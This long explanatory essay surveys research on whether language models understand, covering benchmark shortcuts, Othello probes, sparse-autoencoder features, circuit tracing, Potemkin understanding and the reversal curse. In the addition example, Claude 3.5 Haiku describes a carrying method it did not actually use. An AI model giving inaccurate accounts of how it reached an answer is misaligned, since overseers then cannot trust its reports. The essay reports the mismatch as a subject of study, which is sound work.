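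Suppose that 90% of people who understand a subject pass an exam on it, and 5% of people who don't understand it also pass. If half the candidates understand the subject, 95% of those who pass understand it. Now suppose that a system would pass 90% of the time if it understood the subject and 80% of the time if it didn't, because it can use shortcuts that people can't. If we start with an even chance that the system understands, a pass raises that probability only to 53%, so the same result is much weaker evidence of understanding.

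Mitchell and Krakauer describe a benchmark in which a program had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. The argument might be that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The options were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Google's model BERT came close to human scores. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right option. When they altered the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

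People taking the test would probably never notice such a pattern. Larger models can use much subtler patterns, and Mitchell and Krakauer think any test of this kind might contain correlations that would allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. This problem is separate from contamination because it can occur even if none of the test questions appear in the training text.

If taken too far, the worry about shortcuts makes every test worthless. A shortcut that fails when someone rewrites the questions is clearly different from understanding, but one that worked on every variation anyone could devise would be hard to tell apart from the ability to use words correctly in new cases. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call it a shortcut.

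*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a definition based only on answers. An agent understands a subject if it does well enough across the whole range of relevant questions and almost never gives a ridiculous answer. Examiners can estimate how well it does and how often it gives ridiculous answers from a large random sample of questions. If it gives no ridiculous answers to 3,000 randomly chosen questions, they can be 95% confident that it would give them to fewer than about one question in 1,000. Good explanations reduce the number of questions needed, because someone who can explain an answer can usually answer similar questions. This test is much stricter than most exams, but someone who accepts Block's argument will still want to know how the agent produced its answers.

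Tests can also lose validity as models change. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure fluid understanding. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Beckmann and Queloz write that language models typically do worse at this than people. However, models' scores on the original puzzles have risen sharply. Either newer models can discover such rules as they work, or training on similar material has made the puzzles familiar. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

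Interpreting a model's failures requires the same caution. A person who can't count the letters in a short word probably can't spell it. But a model may make that mistake because it receives tokens instead of letters, so the error is weak evidence of what it knows about the word's meaning.

### The best recent case on each side

Beckmann and Queloz make perhaps the strongest recent case that models understand, because they say what would count as understanding and then look for it inside networks. They conclude that models have internal structures that work like important parts of human understanding. They also explain why this finding should not inspire much trust in models. People can notice that a rule of thumb has failed and look for a simpler principle, whereas a model combines sound procedures with shallow rules, and the shallow rules sometimes determine its output.

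On the sceptical side, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if suitable intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. If waves happen to wash pebbles into the shape of the word "HELP", for example, nobody is asking for help. The paper rejects the replies that models borrow meaning from the people whose words they use and that conceptual roles are enough to give words meaning.

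Mandelkern and Linzen's account of inherited reference challenges the first premise. Piantadosi and Hill challenge the second because they think that a model's words express internal states that already have a conceptual role, and that larger models probably do some implicit planning. Their evidence for planning is thin, and conceptual roles alone may not amount to an intention to say something.

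The two positions could both be right. A calculator's display arguably means something only because people read it as a number, but the calculator still adds. Similarly, a model's sentences could depend on readers for their meaning while the network connects facts and principles internally.

### What facts about training can establish

Facts about training show what information a network could have learned from and what kind of performance training favoured. From them we can conclude that a model trained only on text has had no chance to learn which side is left, and that nothing in a base model's training directly favours a truth over a popular mistake. These facts also suggest that shortcuts are likely wherever a simple rule gives the right answer in almost all of the training text.

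How far the way a model is trained can settle whether it understands depends on what "understand" means. If it means using words correctly in new cases, the evidence is the model's behaviour, and the training data matter mainly for deciding which cases are new. If it means conscious comprehension, the training method can't currently settle the question, because no accepted theory connects training methods with experience.

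Reference is a special case because, if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the history of training partly determines what an internal state is about. Two identical networks with different histories could then refer to different things. Knowing the training objective would still not be enough to tell what a state is about, because researchers would also have to know which states training preserved and why.

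The deciding evidence for whether a model grasps how facts fit together is inside the network. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting an internal state as something like a belief. It should be generally accurate, fit logically with the model's other such states, work the same way across different subjects, and affect what the model does. Researchers can test all four on a finished network without knowing how it was trained.

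## Evidence of understanding inside models and in their errors

Researchers look for evidence of understanding in the mistakes a network makes and in its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Some studies read this activity, some change it, and some do both.

### Probes and interventions

Probes, the simple classifiers that Laubrock trained on internal vectors, are a standard tool for reading a network's activity. To test whether a network tracks the number of a sentence's subject, researchers run it on thousands of sentences, save one layer's vector for each sentence, and label each vector "singular" or "plural". They train the probe on most of these examples and test it on the rest, leaving the network's own parameters unchanged.

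A high score can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may compute the property itself. A linear probe computes only weighted sums, so it succeeds only if the vectors already separate the property in a simple way, but a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer and can compute much more. Researchers therefore compare the score with that of a probe trained on a network with random parameters. Second, the network may contain the information without using it, so Radford and colleagues also fixed the value of their sentiment unit while the network generated text.

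This kind of intervention addresses the second problem. Researchers change a vector in the middle of the computation, let the remaining layers run, and watch the output. If changing "plural" to "singular" makes the network write "is" instead of "are", the later layers must use what the researchers changed. Any large enough disturbance can alter an output, so in a good experiment researchers also predict the new output or make random changes of the same size for comparison.

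### A board the network never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A reader who has only a list of moves therefore has to follow the whole game to work out who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and it was given no information about which squares were neighbours. After training, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training. A second network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, predicted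 an illegal move 0.02% of the time on new games, so memorising games can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error in any layer.

| Probe | Random parameters | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues borrowed a tool from training. Backpropagation can compute how a loss would change with an internal vector as easily as with a parameter. They used it to adjust the vector x until the probe read a slightly different board, with one disc changed:

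x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss when the altered board is treated as correct, and α is the step size. The researchers repeated the change in several layers because later layers partly restored the original board from earlier information.

The network's predictions then matched the altered board. In 1,000 positions from legal play, its list of legal moves averaged 0.12 errors against the altered board, counting both missing and wrong moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions can't have appeared in training, so the network must have calculated the moves from the board it represented.

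The linear probe had failed because the researchers labelled discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network represents them as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. If m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and s is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then a disc is black when m × s = 1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't produce this product, but it can read m directly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that researchers could then change the predicted moves with a simple linear adjustment. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear probe works even on a network with one layer, so at least some of the board is available without a long chain of calculation.

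### Gaps in the board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubted that such networks rely on the board. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 examples. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give those sequences the same label, even if only one of them was among the examples.

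Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer trained to predict Othello moves. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A network with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to generalise according to the board. It tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to write out the board, many of the boards had wrong squares but allowed exactly the same moves as the true board.

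The way the network learns helps explain these gaps. Rofin and colleagues expected the network to represent a square less well if it doesn't affect which moves are legal next, because direct learning from the next prediction can't help there. Their probes did read such squares less accurately, and the measured contribution of direct learning to representing them was indistinguishable from zero.

The network's information about the board is incomplete, but it includes more than a list of legal moves. In another test by Vafa and colleagues, networks were trained to identify which player had more discs. The transformer already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, while one starting from random parameters reached 75.4%.

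### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A language model has to represent far more concepts than its vectors have entries, so one entry rarely stands for one concept. Researchers instead look for directions, each of which is a particular combination of many entries. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic searched for them in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild each of the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Its loss has two parts:

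loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the strengths of the directions used)

The constant λ sets the penalty for using more directions. When the penalty is large enough, the network uses only a few for each vector, and many of these have a recognisable meaning.

One of the millions of features represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz report that it responded to text about the bridge in different languages and to images of it. It reached its highest values only for this bridge, though other bridges and San Francisco landmarks could activate it weakly. Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model now answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," whereas before the change it had replied that it had none.

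The intervention shows that later layers use this direction as information about the bridge, which a probe alone could not have shown. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the feature never reaches such values without intervention. The model also applied the bridge's name to something that is not a bridge, so having the feature doesn't guarantee that the model uses it correctly.

Other features respond to varied material. One for transport infrastructure responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a feature for eyes, reported in 2025, that responds to the colon in ":)" and to lines of computer code that draw eyes. The examples for each feature have few words in common, so counts of neighbouring words poorly explain why one feature responds to them all.

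### Two-step recall, rhyme and addition

A feature for a bridge represents a single concept, but answering a question often takes several steps. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, followed which features influenced which, and checked the results by intervening in the original model. The blog post *J-Space* (2026) places the study among many earlier claims to have read a model's mind.

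In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found that features for Texas became active between the mention of Dallas and the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both a two-step inference and a memorised association.

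In another experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Its second line ended in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green" and did not rhyme. The model had therefore represented the last word in advance, and that representation shaped the rest of the line. This differs from ordinary look-ahead, which the evidence from Gemma 2 suggested is a by-product of predicting neighbouring words.

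The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum and the other worked out its last digit. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second finds that 6 + 9 ends in 5, the only possible answer is 95. But when asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

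The mismatch makes sense given how models learn. Predicting sums trains a network to add by whatever method lowers the loss. Predicting textbooks trains it to explain addition as people do, and next-token prediction doesn't require that explanation to match the method the network uses. A model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer, even when the answer and the explanation are both arithmetically correct.

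These examples are among the method's successes. The researchers wrote that it gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Concepts a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of which internal representations a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues mostly examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they computed

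J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is a vector in that layer and h_final is a vector in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Averaging matters because a direction might lead to the word "spider" in one unusual context without generally standing for spiders.

The researchers used J to list the words that a vector disposed the model to say. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

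The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers also exchanged the directions for the answers. Exchanging the animals worked only in earlier layers than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the leading candidates in successively later layers of Opus 4.5 were 21, 42 and 49.

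The most informative experiment used the same fact in several tasks. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
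| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? (It contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The model needs to know the language for all five tasks, but only the first three depended on the direction the researchers changed. It must therefore hold the information in at least one other form, which it uses to write Spanish but not to answer questions about it. Similarly, when the researchers suppressed the ten most active word directions across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

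Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations with the thoughts that people can describe and deliberately reason with. The comparison comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, but the study takes no position on whether the model experiences anything. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache mention that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

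The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it works better for some than for others. In a test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Countries worked best, and number words were among the failures. The model may calculate with small numbers somewhere else, or the directions may be the wrong ones. The main results also come from a company studying its own models, whose parameters outsiders can't inspect.

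### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

The same paper by Vafa and colleagues contains one of the clearest cases of a model predicting well without learning the underlying rule. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

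Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force and then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. It found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even contain the distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

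They also ran a small test on three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the others. Within one system the masses don't change, so the force times the square of the distance (F × r²) is constant, and a single known force determines all the others. If the force is 8 at a distance of 10, it is 2 at a distance of 20. Most of the models' estimates were poor.

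These models can state Newton's law, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. The test therefore measured whether they would recognise the law in unlabelled data, which is harder than applying it when asked. All three models date from 2025, and we can't infer from a test on five solar systems how models from 2026 would do.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the small network failed partly because of how it received the data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

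Correcting this was not enough. When Liu and colleagues gave a network continuous coordinates and up to 100 earlier positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. This is how the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits, before Newton explained them. The force appeared accurately only when the network could see just the last two positions. For short time steps, the next position is approximately

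next = 2 × current − previous + (force / mass) × (time step)²

A network given two positions has to work out the force to predict well, but a network given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

Fitting the ellipse also gave more accurate predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so on this task, reducing the loss favoured describing the orbit over using the law behind it. But the evidence for the force comes only from probes, so it doesn't establish that the network used the force to make predictions. The experiments also used simpler orbits than the original study.

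### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Language models also make mistakes that would be surprising in a person who had given the same correct answers. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

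Potemkin understanding is named after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone but still misinterprets the concept elsewhere. These definitions are precise enough for researchers to measure the general problem with giving models exams designed for people.

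Definitions served as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to judge whether examples fitted the concepts it had defined correctly, produce its own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The table shows how often the models failed.

| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
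|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper reports a rate of 0.55 for judging examples, on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing is wrong half the time, so the models were wrong in about 28% of cases, and the first column shows the halved rates. The rates for individual models are also uncertain, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points each for producing examples.

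The definition of a keystone assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. But teachers know plenty of students who can recite the definition of a sunk cost and still misjudge an example. Researchers would have to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly to find out how unusual the models' failures are. The formal definition also requires the right answer in every possible case, which few people would achieve for a concept such as analogy.

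Some of the tasks also measure more than understanding. Rhymes and syllables are harder for a model that receives tokens instead of letters and sounds. In the psychology tasks, the models had to find biases in posts from an online forum. Experts supplied the labels, but such cases can be debatable. These objections weaken the comparison with people more than they weaken the basic finding, because game theory has exact rules and the paper reports failures there too.

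All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers but did no better overall than GPT-4o, so reasoning alone didn't remove the problem at that time. Newer models are probably better at many of these tasks, but higher scores wouldn't by themselves show that the gap between defining and using a concept has closed. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the test on 2026 models, including the comparison between each definition and its uses.

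### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. They invented people and a description for each, such as the director of a particular film, and fine-tuned models on sentences that always put the name and description in the same order. A GPT-3 model trained with descriptions first gave the correct name for 96.7% of the descriptions, but the correct description for only 0.1% of the names.

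The loss explains why. Suppose the sentence is "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington". Training raises the probability of the name after the title. It contains no question in which the name comes first and the title is the answer. The rules of probability connect the two directions:

P(title | name) = P(name | title) × P(title) / P(name)

A system that applied this formula would learn both directions at once. A language model instead computes each probability from the text so far, and updating one doesn't necessarily change the other.

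Berglund and colleagues found the same imbalance in GPT-4's answers about real people. The model could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Pfeiffer's son. Web pages about famous people often mention their parents, but few pages start from the parent.

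The failure lies in how training stores a fact. Models can usually reverse a statement easily when it is in the prompt, because attention gives them access to both parts. People have a milder version of the problem. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and vocabulary learned from French to English is harder to use from English to French.

Several methods reduce the reversal curse. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on copies with the order of words or longer segments reversed. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw conclusions, including reversals, from statements in its prompt, then added those conclusions to the training data. Models that learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, instead of always predicting the next one, also do better at reversals.

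Despite this evidence, the newest models may still have the problem. Ordinary next-token prediction still trains only one direction at a time, so the cause remains unless developers supply the other direction too. The problem is less likely to show up in current models with well-known facts, because these appear in the training text in both orders. A model that reasons before it answers can also list possible children of Mary Lee Pfeiffer and check each one's mother. Outsiders rarely know which facts appeared in only one order in a model's training text, so they can't easily test whether the largest 2026 models still fail on them.

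### Rules and shortcuts in the same model

The results of the interventions and the failures are consistent with each other if one model contains several mechanisms of different quality. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanism produces the answer to a given task, rather than where language models as a class fall between word statistics and human understanding.

Of their three tiers, concepts have the strongest evidence. The bridge feature connects very different descriptions and affects what the model writes, and the exchange of "spider" and "ant" shows that the model uses a concept in an ordinary calculation. The evidence for tracking the state of the world is mixed. The Othello network calculates legal moves from a board, but it represents the squares that matter for the next move better than the rest. General principles have the weakest support. The small network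 that learned clock addition found one, but the orbit network made excellent predictions without learning the law of gravity.

Much of this variation follows from which errors training corrected. A model can predict legal moves without tracking every square on the board, and it can predict a planet's position from a good ellipse without working out the force. Training on a sentence in one order also gives it no practice with the reverse order. The gap between defining and using concepts may have a similar cause, since standard definitions are common in training text, while new applications can't be copied from it. Nobody has tested that explanation directly in the models that showed the gap.

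The intervention studies include models from late 2025, while the studies of failures used older or much smaller ones, which could make current models look worse than they are. The intervention studies could also make models look better than they are, because researchers usually trace cases in which the model gives the right answer, and the published examples are often the ones they could explain. Exchanging concepts succeeded in 70% of cases. In the other 30%, the model may have used another route, or the method may have missed the relevant one.

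A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacks a representation or fails to use it. Laubrock's models represented who had written a text but often didn't use that information in their answers. A model that defines a rhyme scheme and then breaks it could also be failing to use what it represents. Researchers could test this by finding the features that are active during the definition, checking whether they are also active when the model writes the poem, and strengthening them to see whether the rhymes improve.
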